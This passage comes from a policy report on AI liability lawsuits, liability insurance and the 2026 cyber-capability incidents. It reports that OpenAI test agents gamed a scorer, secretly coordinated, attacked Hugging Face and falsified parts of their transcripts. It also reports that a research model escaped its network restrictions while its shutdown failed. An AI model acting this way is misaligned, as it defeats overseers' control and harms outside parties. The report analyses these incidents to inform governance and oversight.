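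In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of a 16-year-old Californian sued in August 2025 after their son's suicide. Seven more suits followed on 6 November. MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) reports that lawyers in the new suits alleged OpenAI had knowingly released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was manipulative and too eager to please. This allegation bears most directly on release because it treats the decision to launch as the wrongful act.

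Developers have fewer defences than social networks had, because a chatbot's answers come from the company's own product. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that courts have rejected attempts to use Section 230, the law that protects websites from liability for what their users post.

States also began suing in 2026. On 1 June, Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman for negligence, strict liability, public nuisance and deceptive practices, seeking an injunction and up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The harms in its complaint include a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*, so Florida is trying to hold OpenAI responsible for another person's crime.

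Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they want court orders to change how ChatGPT works, and some also ask the courts to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can demonstrate that those models are aligned with human values. Such an order would restrict a model before it existed, which damages could not do, but it is only remotely connected to the consumer-protection laws on which the states rely. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that the states share the same lawyers and that large parts of the complaints are identical, so the eight suits are not fully independent.

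| Case | From harm to lawsuit | Result by late 2026 | Related change to the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia* | 237 days | Settled | Character.AI ended open-ended chat for under-18s in November 2025 |
| *Raine* | 137 days | No finding of liability | OpenAI added parental controls in September 2025 |
| Seven suits over GPT-4o | Varies | No finding of liability | OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 |
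| Florida | 410 days from the shooting | No finding of liability | OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026 |

Companies changed their products long before any judgment. OpenAI launched its parental controls 34 days after the Raine family sued. Character.AI announced new safety features on the day of the *Garcia* complaint, though it took another 13 months to end open-ended chat for minors.

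It is hard to say how much of this the lawsuits caused. Character.AI mentioned news reports and questions from regulators when it explained its ban. In September 2025 Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, was "encouraged" by OpenAI's response to the Raine case, according to Bloomberg Government's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). OpenAI needed Bonta's approval for its corporate restructuring at the time, which gave it another reason to please him. OpenAI said it was retiring GPT-4o because few people still chose it.

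None of these changes kept a new frontier model off the market. Parental controls and age limits narrow a release, but they would not reduce a model's ability to break into networks. OpenAI had also withdrawn a faulty product without a lawsuit in April 2025, when it reversed an overly flattering update to GPT-4o within days.

### California's suit over OpenAI's testing

California Attorney General Bonta's lawsuit of 16 November 2026 concerns how OpenAI develops and tests its models, not a product it sold. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the July attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable". It says OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with exploitable flaws, after deliberately removing the safeguards it puts on its public models, and ignored or missed earlier signs that agents had escaped. The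 complaint also says OpenAI has admitted to Bonta's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

California relies on two laws. One prohibits unfair and deceptive business practices, and the state says that OpenAI's public assurances about secure testing were misleading. The other allows public officials to stop a public nuisance, a condition that endangers or interferes with a whole community. Neither requires the state to show that a particular Californian was injured.

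California wants a judge to order OpenAI to end the alleged nuisance, change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026) reports that the state also wants $2,500 for each proven violation of the unfair-practices law. The total would depend on what the court counts as a violation. Hugging Face recorded about 17,600 actions by the attackers, and if each one counted, the penalty would be about $44 million. That is less than five days of fines at the maximum rate under the proposed FRONTIER Act. If the court instead counted each Californian who had relied on misleading statements, and there were a million of them, the penalty would be $2.5 billion.

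The injunction would matter more than the money because it could set conditions on how OpenAI tests unreleased models, which a licence for release might not do. But a judge would have to decide what counts as adequate containment, with less technical help than a specialised agency would have.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the state seemed to be blaming one company for a problem all the leading developers have found, Boone reports. He added that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Bonta's office.

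The first part of that reply is a weaker defence than it may seem. American courts treat an industry's usual practice as evidence of reasonable care, but since *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a case about tugboats without radios, they have also accepted that an entire industry can be careless. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) notes testimony to Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test. If every major developer knew of the problem, the attack looks more foreseeable. OpenAI's complaint about selective enforcement is fairer, since a ruling against it alone would leave its competitors' testing unchanged.

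The two sides also disagree about how open OpenAI has been. California says that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. If true, this resembles what Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods found after data breaches. The lawsuit may make other developers more guarded, because the state cites nearly a decade of OpenAI's published warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks as evidence that the company knew the danger. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

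California sued 126 days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, but OpenAI had already reported stronger safeguards and monitoring in August. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) indicates that Bonta's investigation was public by early September and notes that the restructuring agreement bound OpenAI to security commitments. Some of the improvements may therefore reflect fear of legal action, but OpenAI also had to secure its own systems after the agents compromised them.

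A final judgment could take much longer. In California's best-known precedent for using public nuisance law against an industry, Santa Clara County sued lead paint manufacturers in 2000, won at trial in 2013 and settled for $305 million in 2019. A case that long could end years after the AI model at issue was withdrawn. OpenAI, for example, offered GPT-4o in ChatGPT for 21 months.

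## Insurance: conditions, exclusions and compulsory cover

A court may award damages years after an injury, but a developer with liability insurance pays for that risk in advance through annual premiums. The insurer loses money if a model causes harm that the policy covers, so it has a reason to find out how dangerous the model is and ask for changes before its release. The developer is more likely to make those changes if it badly needs the policy.

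### What an insurer can demand

An insurer can charge more for a riskier model, make cover conditional on safeguards, audit the developer, or refuse to insure the model. A policy might cover a new model only after an outside laboratory has tested its hacking ability, or only while the developer keeps certain filters running. If the developer ignored those terms, the insurer could refuse to pay a claim.

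Insurers have promoted safety in other industries. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, describes how fire insurers encouraged brick construction in eighteenth-century Philadelphia, and how motor insurers later paid for crash ratings and lobbied for compulsory airbags. The Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*, which condenses a 2012 paper by the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue, gives a reason to expect this. Insurers lose money when they misjudge a risk, whereas regulators are not paid by results and have no general advantage in obtaining the detailed information they need about companies' conduct.

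Refusing to insure a model doesn't stop its release unless the law, a lender or a customer requires the developer to have insurance. US law requires it of nuclear reactor operators, who cannot get a licence without proof of cover. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers $32.5 billion, many insurers limited terrorism cover or stopped selling it. Banks often made that cover a condition of their loans, so, as Trout recounts, major construction projects stalled and the government had to support the market.

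Customers are the most likely to require AI developers to carry insurance. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes that developers can hardly sell to large companies without general liability and cyber policies. But a policy can satisfy a customer's purchasing department while excluding the most serious risks. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, therefore recommend that government contracts require frontier developers to have explicit cover for AI risks. Like other contract conditions, this one would not apply to a developer that only gives away open weights.

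Frontier developers already release models without adequate insurance. Trout wrote in January 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic could not buy enough because the multibillion-dollar lawsuits against them had made insurers reluctant, and Anthropic released Fable 5 five months later.

### Moral hazard and the insurer's influence

Insurance can also make a developer less careful, because someone else will pay for part of the damage. Economists call this moral hazard. Trout's 2025 paper treats the effect of insurance on safety as a balance:

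*net reduction in harm = harm the insurer prevents − harm that moral hazard adds*

If the result is positive, insurance has what Trout calls a net regulatory effect. The baseline is a developer that has no insurance but still faces lawsuits and market pressure.

An insurer can prevent more harm if the developer would otherwise take too little care. Trout gives several reasons to expect this of frontier developers. They are racing for market share, and their competitors benefit from any safety research they pay for. An accident at one company could turn the public against the whole industry, yet each company would prefer that the others pay to prevent one. Young companies with optimistic founders also tend to neglect rare disasters. Trout gives less weight to developers being judgment-proof (unable to pay the damages they owe), since companies as large as Google and Microsoft could pay a $20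 billion judgment.

The insurer must also make the effort to get policyholders to be more careful. Trout expects the most effort from a specialised insurer with a few large policyholders and potential losses big enough to threaten its own survival. Research on pollution insurance gives this some support. Cover for oil spills and leaking storage tanks seems to make companies more careful, though cover for small, frequent pollution sometimes seems to make them more careless.

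Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance for AI systems and would benefit if governments relied more on insurers. Trout completed the research before joining, and AIUC did not pay for it. The paper's preferred solution, a non-profit insurer owned by the developers, could take business away from AIUC.

The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz are much more sceptical. They argue that insurers mostly limit damage that insurance itself causes. A policy makes its holder less careful. Deductibles, inspections and conditions restore some of that care, but losses may still be no lower than they would have been without the policy. Competition also discourages insurers from spending money on making their customers safer, because another insurer can then offer those safer customers a lower premium.

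This objection applies well to ordinary commercial insurance, and Trout largely accepts it there. Both sides also agree that specialised insurers can reduce losses. They disagree about how often the conditions for this occur, and Trout thinks a government would have to create them for frontier AI.

### What the insurer can see

In the earlier liability example, a $300 million precaution would have halved a 1 per cent chance of $100 billion in harm. The developer had only $20 billion to lose, so under strict liability the precaution would have reduced its expected losses by $100 million.

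Suppose the law now makes the developer insure the other $80 billion. The fair premium, which leaves out the insurer's expenses and profit, is 1 per cent of $80 billion, or $800 million. If the insurer can confirm that the developer has taken the precaution, the chance of a claim falls to 0.5 per cent and the premium to $400 million. The developer then saves $400 million on its premium and $100 million on its own expected losses, more than the $300 million the precaution costs.

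If the insurer cannot observe the precaution, it must charge the same premium whether or not the developer takes it. The developer's saving falls back to $100 million, so the developer again skips the precaution. Insuring the entire $100 billion would be worse, because the developer would have nothing of its own at stake.

| Insurance | Can the insurer observe the precaution? | Developer's saving | Does it pay $300 million? |
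|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | $100 million | No |
| $80 billion above the developer's own $20 billion | Yes | $500 million | Yes |
| $80 billion above the developer's own $20 billion | No | $100 million | No |
| The full $100 billion | Yes | $500 million | Yes |
| The full $100 billion | No | Nothing | No |

No insurer sells $80 billion of cover. Trout estimates that a single company can buy at most $20 billion, by combining several policies. With that cover and its own $20 billion, the developer would save $100 million on its premium and $200 million in total, which is still too little to justify the precaution. On a $2 billion policy, the precaution would lower the fair premium by only $10 million. At the limits insurers offer, a lower premium alone would not persuade this developer to take the precaution. The insurer would have to make it a condition of cover that the developer needed.

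An insurer also charges only for losses its customer might have to pay. The Institute for Law & AI's comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) warn that insurance probably will not work without liability. If a safe harbour protected developers from claims over misuse, for example, their insurers would have little reason to worry about misuse.

If a claimant has to prove negligence, an insurer may find it cheaper to pay for good lawyers than for better safeguards. Trout therefore favours strict liability for catastrophes. Trout's example is workplace injury, for which American states made employers clearly liable in the 1910s. Insurers then sent safety engineers into factories, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, although better machinery also contributed.

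### Exclusions and specialist policies in 2026

Most American insurers build their general liability policies from standard wording by ISO, part of the data company Verisk. Since January 2026 ISO has offered insurers optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest exclusion removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and harms such as defamation if they arise out of generative AI.

Insurers adopted the exclusions quickly. In August, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force. No admitted insurance product (one from a state-licensed insurer on regulated terms) replaced the lost cover. By September, the ISO exclusion was on thousands of policies (Rosanes, 2026, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*). *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing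 as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) also found insurers preparing to exclude AI risks.

Most of the policyholders affected use AI rather than develop it. A builder or hospital that cannot insure its use of a model may put off buying it, and enough lost sales might persuade the developer to make changes. But this pressure depends on customers knowing that they have lost cover. According to Erin Kenneally, whose company supplies insurers with evidence for pricing AI risk, many companies have lost it without realising (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*).

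Many other policies do not mention AI. In *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, Rosanes (2026) describes a divided market in which silent wording could lead to disputed claims. In *Arising Out of AI?*, Lyons (2026) expects exclusions to cause disputes too, because AI now contributes to so much ordinary work. American courts usually interpret ambiguous wording in the policyholder's favour, so some insurers may find they have covered AI risks without charging for them.

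A blanket exclusion is a poor way to make models safer. The ISO wording excludes both a harmless customer-service chatbot and a model that can break into networks, so neither developer gains anything by improving its safeguards. An insurer that has excluded AI also has no financial reason to monitor it. The exclusion does remove moral hazard, because the policyholder bears the whole loss, but that helps little if the policyholder can't pay.

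Specialist insurers come closer to supervising AI developers. Trout names AIUC, Armilla AI, Testudo and Vouch among the new companies in this market. AIUC has published an audit standard, AIUC-1, which covers security, reliability, data protection and the misuse of AI for cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction. An outside auditor checks the controls of the company seeking certification, which must then repeat technical tests every quarter to keep its certificate. Kenneally says ordinary cybersecurity controls did not help in 92 per cent of AI incidents, so such a standard may be necessary.

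However, these policies are mainly for businesses that build products on other companies' models, and their limits have generally been in the tens of millions of dollars. A $50 million policy would cover 0.05 per cent of the $100 billion loss in the example.

Frontier developers can buy more cover than that, but still not much. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, though another source gave a lower figure.

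Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), the company warned that a catastrophic incident could cause losses beyond insurers' capacity or expertise, and that extra safety testing could affect its competitive position. Trout hopes an insurer would counteract this kind of competitive pressure. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes a further warning that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

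Companies list remote dangers in IPO filings partly to protect themselves from shareholders' lawsuits, so these warnings are not forecasts. Anthropic's experience with claims is better evidence. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that insurance did not fully cover the company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The settlement was far smaller than the losses from a catastrophe would be, and Anthropic continued to release models. It has also given unlimited indemnities, which are promises to cover other parties' losses.

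### Compulsory cover for nuclear power

American electricity companies were reluctant to build nuclear power stations in the 1950s because they could not get affordable insurance. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which required operators to carry liability insurance, made them responsible for nearly all claims, and promised government money for losses above the insured amount. Insurers combined their funds in a pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers.

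Since January 2024 the operator of a large commercial US reactor has had to carry $500 million of liability insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country contributes up to about $166 million for each of its reactors, payable at up to about $25 million a year. With some 95 reactors in the scheme, that adds nearly $15.8 billion, for a total of about $16.3 billion. Operators' liability ends there, and Congress decides whether to pay victims more. The Fukushima accident of 2011 has cost Japan well over $100 billion, so even this scheme would cover only a fraction of the cost of a worst-case accident.

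Private insurers have not become much more willing to take on nuclear risk since 1957. They offered $60 million of cover then, worth nearly $700 million today, and now provide $500 million.

Trout describes how the pool's nuclear engineers inspect customers' power stations and add a surcharge to the premium based on what they find. These surcharges correlate with the federal regulator's findings, which suggests that the engineers can tell safer operators from riskier ones.

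But the pool was already insuring operators when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979. The industry then created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants, and Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by its policyholders. Operators must belong to the institute to buy the mutual's insurance, and the inspectors' findings affect their premiums.

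Serious safety incidents at American reactors have since fallen by more than 90%. Trout gives insurers much of the credit, but their influence is hard to separate from that of the federal regulator, which tightened its rules after the accident and can revoke an operator's licence. Peer pressure works better when backed by the threat of regulatory action. The inspection body, for example, once helped to force out a company's chief executive by passing damaging information to the regulator.

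### Why cyber insurers had less influence

No general law makes companies insure against cyberattacks, and many insurers compete for their business. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) explain why these insurers did little to improve security. Victims kept many attacks secret, so insurers lacked data. Insurers assessed customers through long questionnaires that missed important technical details, and they resisted more intrusive checks for fear of losing business. Premiums mostly depended on a company's revenue and industry. Extra spending on security, like the unobserved precaution in the example above, usually didn't lower a company's premium. Schwarcz and Wolff's doubts about liability also rest on this history.

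Insurers had some successes in cybersecurity. According to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, their worries helped spread multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Trout adds that cyber insurers now continuously scan customers' systems for weaknesses instead of relying on annual questionnaires.

Cyber insurance has been profitable. In 2017 the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks caused about $3 billion in insured losses, yet Trout reports that American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4 per cent of their premiums that year. Evidently, an insurer with thousands of customers can charge enough to make a profit without knowing which of them are careful. Trout thinks even crude premiums would help with AI, because developers operating on a larger scale would pay more. That might slow deployment somewhat, but it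 would not reward developers for having better safeguards.

Like nuclear power, frontier AI has a few large companies that an insurer could inspect closely. It is more like cybersecurity in that the technology changes quickly and attackers adapt. An AI developer may replace its main model several times between annual inspections, while a reactor would stay much the same.

### Two designs for an insurance mandate

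Trout compares two laws that would make AI companies buy insurance, focusing on who must buy it, how much cover they need, and what the policy may exclude.

| | Broad and shallow | Narrow and deep |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and businesses that deploy AI | A few frontier developers |
| Harms | A wide range, including small and frequent ones | Specific catastrophes |
| Minimum cover | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
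| Exclusions for catastrophic causes | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Insurance from a company's own subsidiary | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Probable insurer | Competing commercial insurers | A mutual or a compulsory pool |

Trout expects the broad and shallow design to achieve little. Insurers would exclude catastrophes, compete on price for smaller risks and wait until they had claims data to work out what to charge. The largest developers would insure themselves through a captive, a subsidiary that covers only its parent and has no independence from it.

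Under the narrow and deep design, an insurer could lose $2 billion in one accident, so it could not wait for claims before learning about the risks. Trout expects it to study how a catastrophe might happen and to require precautions in advance. The law would forbid insurers from excluding chemical, biological and nuclear weapons or attacks on critical infrastructure, as existing policies almost always do.

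Developers may have difficulty finding an insurer to sell them compulsory cover. Insurers told Trout that they might offer a few hundred million dollars of catastrophic cover, for a yearly premium of 6 to 10 per cent of the limit, but might not offer any cover above about $500 million. If a law required $2 billion of cover and nobody sold it, the law would in effect ban release, however careful the developer was. Trout considers this outcome a failure and wants the government to encourage developers to form a mutual insurer. If developers refused, the government could force commercial insurers into a joint pool, which would be harsher and more expensive.

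A mutual would start with little money. If five developers each paid an annual premium of 10 per cent of a $2 billion limit, it would collect $1 billion a year and need two years without a claim before it could pay one at the full limit. If a claim that large came sooner, other insurers or the government would have to pay the rest.

The mutual would also have little financial reason to demand expensive precautions under a $2 billion policy. In the example, the $300 million precaution reduces the expected claim on such a policy by only $10 million. The members might still insist on it to protect the industry's reputation, the benefit Trout emphasises. But they would also be judging a competitor's product, and could use safety conditions to hold back a rival or agree to keep standards low for everyone.

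The law would need to say which activities require cover. If it applied only to released models, it would not have covered OpenAI's internal tests before the attack on Hugging Face. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine internal use as well as released products, and a mandate could require insurance for both. Trout and another AIUC employee are among the many authors of their paper, so it does not independently confirm Trout's case for insurance.

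### Can insurers price a catastrophe?

Insurers have sometimes estimated the risk of rare disasters better than governments. Trout cites a 1981 study that inferred from nuclear insurance premiums that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor's core about once in every 400 years of operation. The government's estimate was once in 20,000 years. A later study of actual accidents showed that the insurers' estimate was closer.

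Insurers did much worse with dangers they had not considered. Before September 2001, they commonly included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. During the COVID-19 pandemic, life insurers coped fairly well because they had modelled epidemics, while business-interruption insurers lost heavily on lockdowns they had not foreseen. Trout concludes that insurers can price a danger once they recognise it, even if they are unsure how likely it is, and suggests that they regularly study imagined disasters.

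AI catastrophes are now a recognised danger, but their probability is extremely uncertain. For a $2 billion policy, an annual chance of 0.1 per cent implies a fair premium of $2 million, and a chance of 10 per cent implies $200 million. Experience would correct such estimates slowly. The probability that five developers would operate for ten years without a catastrophe is 95 per cent if each developer's annual risk is 0.1 per cent, 61 per cent if it is 1 per cent, and 0.5 per cent if it is 10 per cent. A decade without disaster would make the highest estimate very doubtful but would barely distinguish the other two, and the models would have changed completely by then.

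Trout's best reply is that insurers can test an AI model directly. Testers can attack a model's safeguards cheaply and repeatedly, whereas nobody can safely provoke a nuclear meltdown to study it. Testing would help insurers assess the dangers it can reveal, such as hacking ability, but it would help less in estimating how often criminals will use that ability. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that if an attacker writes malicious software with an AI tool, neither the victim nor the insurer may ever learn that AI was involved.

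Some losses are too large to insure. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* gives the example of a system that kills a million people, which would bankrupt its developer and exceed any plausible policy. At $10 million per death, the damages would be $10 trillion. According to Trout, American property and liability insurers have a combined surplus of about $1.1 trillion to cover all their risks. Insurers could probably set a defensible price for a policy with a fixed limit, but the historical cases give much less reason to think they could tell which AI developer is safer.

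### Renewals, cancellations and new exclusions

Most commercial policies last a year, and insurers usually change their prices and terms at renewal. Schwarcz and Wolff recount that cyber insurers doubled or tripled many premiums only after an unexpected surge of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020.

In the hypothetical case used throughout this report, testers discover the danger on day 10, and an equivalent open-weight model appears on day 150. Suppose the law forbids developers from offering a model without insurance, and the developer withdraws its model as soon as its cover ends.

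California and New York require insurers to give at least 60 days' notice before declining to renew most commercial policies. An insurer that decided on day 10 not to renew could end cover on day 70 at the earliest. For cover to end by day 150, the renewal date would have to fall between day 70 and day 150. If renewals are spread evenly over the year, only about 22 per cent of policies (80 ÷ 365) would renew in that period.

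Cancelling during the policy year can be faster than waiting for renewal. The standard American general liability policy lets an insurer cancel with 30 days' notice, but once a policy has been in force for 60 days, many states require a specific ground, such as fraud or a substantial increase in the risk. If the insurer takes 10 days to decide and can show such a ground, the cover ends on day 50.

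| Insurer's action | Assumption | Cover ends | Protection if insurance is compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses to renew | Renewal falls on day 80 | Day 80 | 70 days |
| Cancels during the year | 10 days to decide, 30 days' notice | Day 50 | 100 days |
| Applies a condition already in the policy | Cover stops the day after a failed test | Day 11 | 139 days |

If insurance is not compulsory, the developer can keep the model online and all three figures may be zero. Ending the cover may also leave people injured afterwards with no insurance to claim against, when the insurer has judged an injury more likely. A law could require the insurer to keep paying victims' claims while the developer withdraws the model.

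New exclusions take longer than any of these. An insurer has to write the exclusion, often file it with state regulators, and normally wait until each policy renews to add it. ISO's exclusions became available in January 2026, and insurers were still adopting them in September. If an insurer began writing an exclusion on day 10, most policies would still lack it on day 150, and adding it would not take the model offline.

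A condition already in the policy could act fastest, and could take effect before release. If the law required cover and the policy excluded a new model until it had passed certain tests, the developer would have to run those tests during internal use. But the insurer would need current information. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and recommend automated monitoring and a new review after every major change. Amazon's researchers, for example, got past Fable 5's safeguards within three days of its release. An insurer that checked yearly, or even quarterly, would probably have learned of this from news reports rather than its own checks.

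## What happened when dangerous cyber capabilities appeared in 2026

Hacking was the first dangerous AI capability to test all five levers in practice. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than almost any human. On 4 November a Chinese developer published the weights of a model that was also very good at this. Most of the year's responses to the danger from governments, courts and developers came between those dates.

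### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Before the announcement, Anthropic spent several weeks using Claude Mythos Preview to look for security flaws unknown to the software's makers. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It found nearly all of them without human guidance and often worked out how to exploit them. One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tools had tested five million times.

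Anthropic attributes these results to the model's general skill at programming and reasoning. If that is right, any developer that makes its models better at programming will also make them better at hacking, even if it doesn't intend to.

Anthropic did not put the model on general sale. It gave access to 11 launch partners, including Microsoft, Apple and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. It offered them up to $100 million in free use, after which they would pay. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that this was the first time Anthropic had published a model card without putting the model on general sale.

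Anthropic limited the release of Mythos without being forced to by procurement, insurance, licensing, liability or compute access. It said it did not yet have safeguards that could block the model's most dangerous answers, and it planned to test new ones on a weaker model first. The company was also discussing Mythos with US officials, so concern about how they might respond may have influenced the decision, but this is speculation.

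The partners used the time to find more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 2 June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was adding about 150 organisations. The figure counts discoveries, which protect users only after someone writes a fix and the users install it.

SingerLewak's *Anthropic’s Mythos Preview* (2026) discusses a reported case of unauthorised access through an outside vendor. By 29 April Anthropic had not named the vendor, explained how it happened or said whether anything further had leaked. Each additional partner could be another route for unauthorised access, so the expansion in June improved the defences of more organisations but also increased this risk.

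Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public 63 days after the announcement, but limited the Mythos models to vetted organisations. In October it replaced the single list of partners with a three-tier access programme that security professionals can apply to join.

### The July attack on Hugging Face

In early July OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of several models with ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which a model must break into software and retrieve a hidden code as proof. OpenAI had turned off the filters that its public models use so that it could measure the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access.

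Two employees of the independent evaluator METR and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating what happened next. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate and sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

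Many of the agents had impossible tasks, so they looked for a way to fool the automated scorer. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. They had already worked out the hidden codes but wrongly assumed that the scorer would check how they had obtained them, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a broadly similar account and says more about the causes. During training, the company had unintentionally rewarded increasingly elaborate cheating. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. OpenAI had also left out protections that its customers get. When it later repeated the test with the instructions and software used in the public ChatGPT, the models'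 tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company did not run such monitoring on these tests. It has since improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident, so the estimate may be too optimistic.

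METR's independence had limits. OpenAI set the period under investigation and could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report notes. METR also says that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its editing decisions. The investigators had over a thousand very long transcripts to read and delegated much of the work to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The attacking agents had also falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts.

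### Could a release control have prevented it?

OpenAI (2026) first described the main model in the attack as a "pre-release model". A week later it said the model was a research prototype it had never intended to release. This matters for licensing because a developer with no plans to release a model has no reason to apply for a licence. The review process in Executive Order 14409 also starts from a planned release, so it would not have covered the prototype either.

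GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part in the attack, fits the argument for licensing less well. OpenAI had shown it to the government before releasing it to the public on 9 July, two days before the agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. Officials reviewing the public version, with its safeguards on, would not have learned how the model would behave in an internal test with the safeguards off.

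Other measures could in principle have applied to the tests. A cloud company could have shut down the computers, an insurer or a public buyer could have required monitoring of internal tests, and a judge could have ordered better containment. Under the proposed FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could have suspended internal use. But all of them would have needed to know about the danger before 11 July, and OpenAI's own managers did not know about it by then.

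An agent first left a message for other agents on 12 May. An internal team noticed some of this activity, and some forbidden internet access, in late May. On 5 July the security team responded to an outage that the agents had caused, but its leaders did not realise that the agents were communicating. The team made repairs, and the tests resumed. On 20 July, nine days after the break-in, OpenAI discovered the link between its agents and the attack, so even an authority that acted within an hour of being told would have been too late.

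Hugging Face's security team had meanwhile detected and stopped the intrusion, which it disclosed on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. In practice, only OpenAI could have prevented the attack, and once it had begun, only Hugging Face could contain it. The levers could have helped beforehand by giving OpenAI a stronger reason to monitor its tests. The prospect of a lawsuit like California's in November might have done so, but a developer that didn't expect such an attack would not have expected to be sued for one.

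### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

After the attack, OpenAI restricted its own work more than any outside party did. It immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and announced the pause on 18 August. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold.

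OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to the attack and to preliminary evidence that Astra, a forthcoming model, might meet the company's own threshold for "Critical" hacking ability. On 7 August, OpenAI decided that Astra might meet the threshold and required monitoring whenever the model used tools. The monitoring took roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) describes the slowdown as possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

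Outside pressure was also growing. B360 Nepal reports that more than 1,000 technology workers had petitioned the US government to support a coordinated slowdown, and that Senator Bernie Sanders had written to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta urging them to pause. Neither the petitioners nor Sanders could compel OpenAI to pause. The company had begun stopping work before either appeal, which suggests that the attack was the main cause of the pause. Fear of regulation or lawsuits may still have influenced how long the pause lasted and how openly OpenAI described it.

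The cause of the second pause is clearer. On 20 September an internal research model got around its network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot while working on a research question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it manually.

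OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, and resumed on 1 October with no internet access for frontier training. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a Reuters story published by KSL, dates the escape to 2 September, but OpenAI's incident report dates it to 20 September. The Senate was already investigating the July attack by then, but OpenAI did not need the Senate to tell it that its shutdown mechanism had failed.

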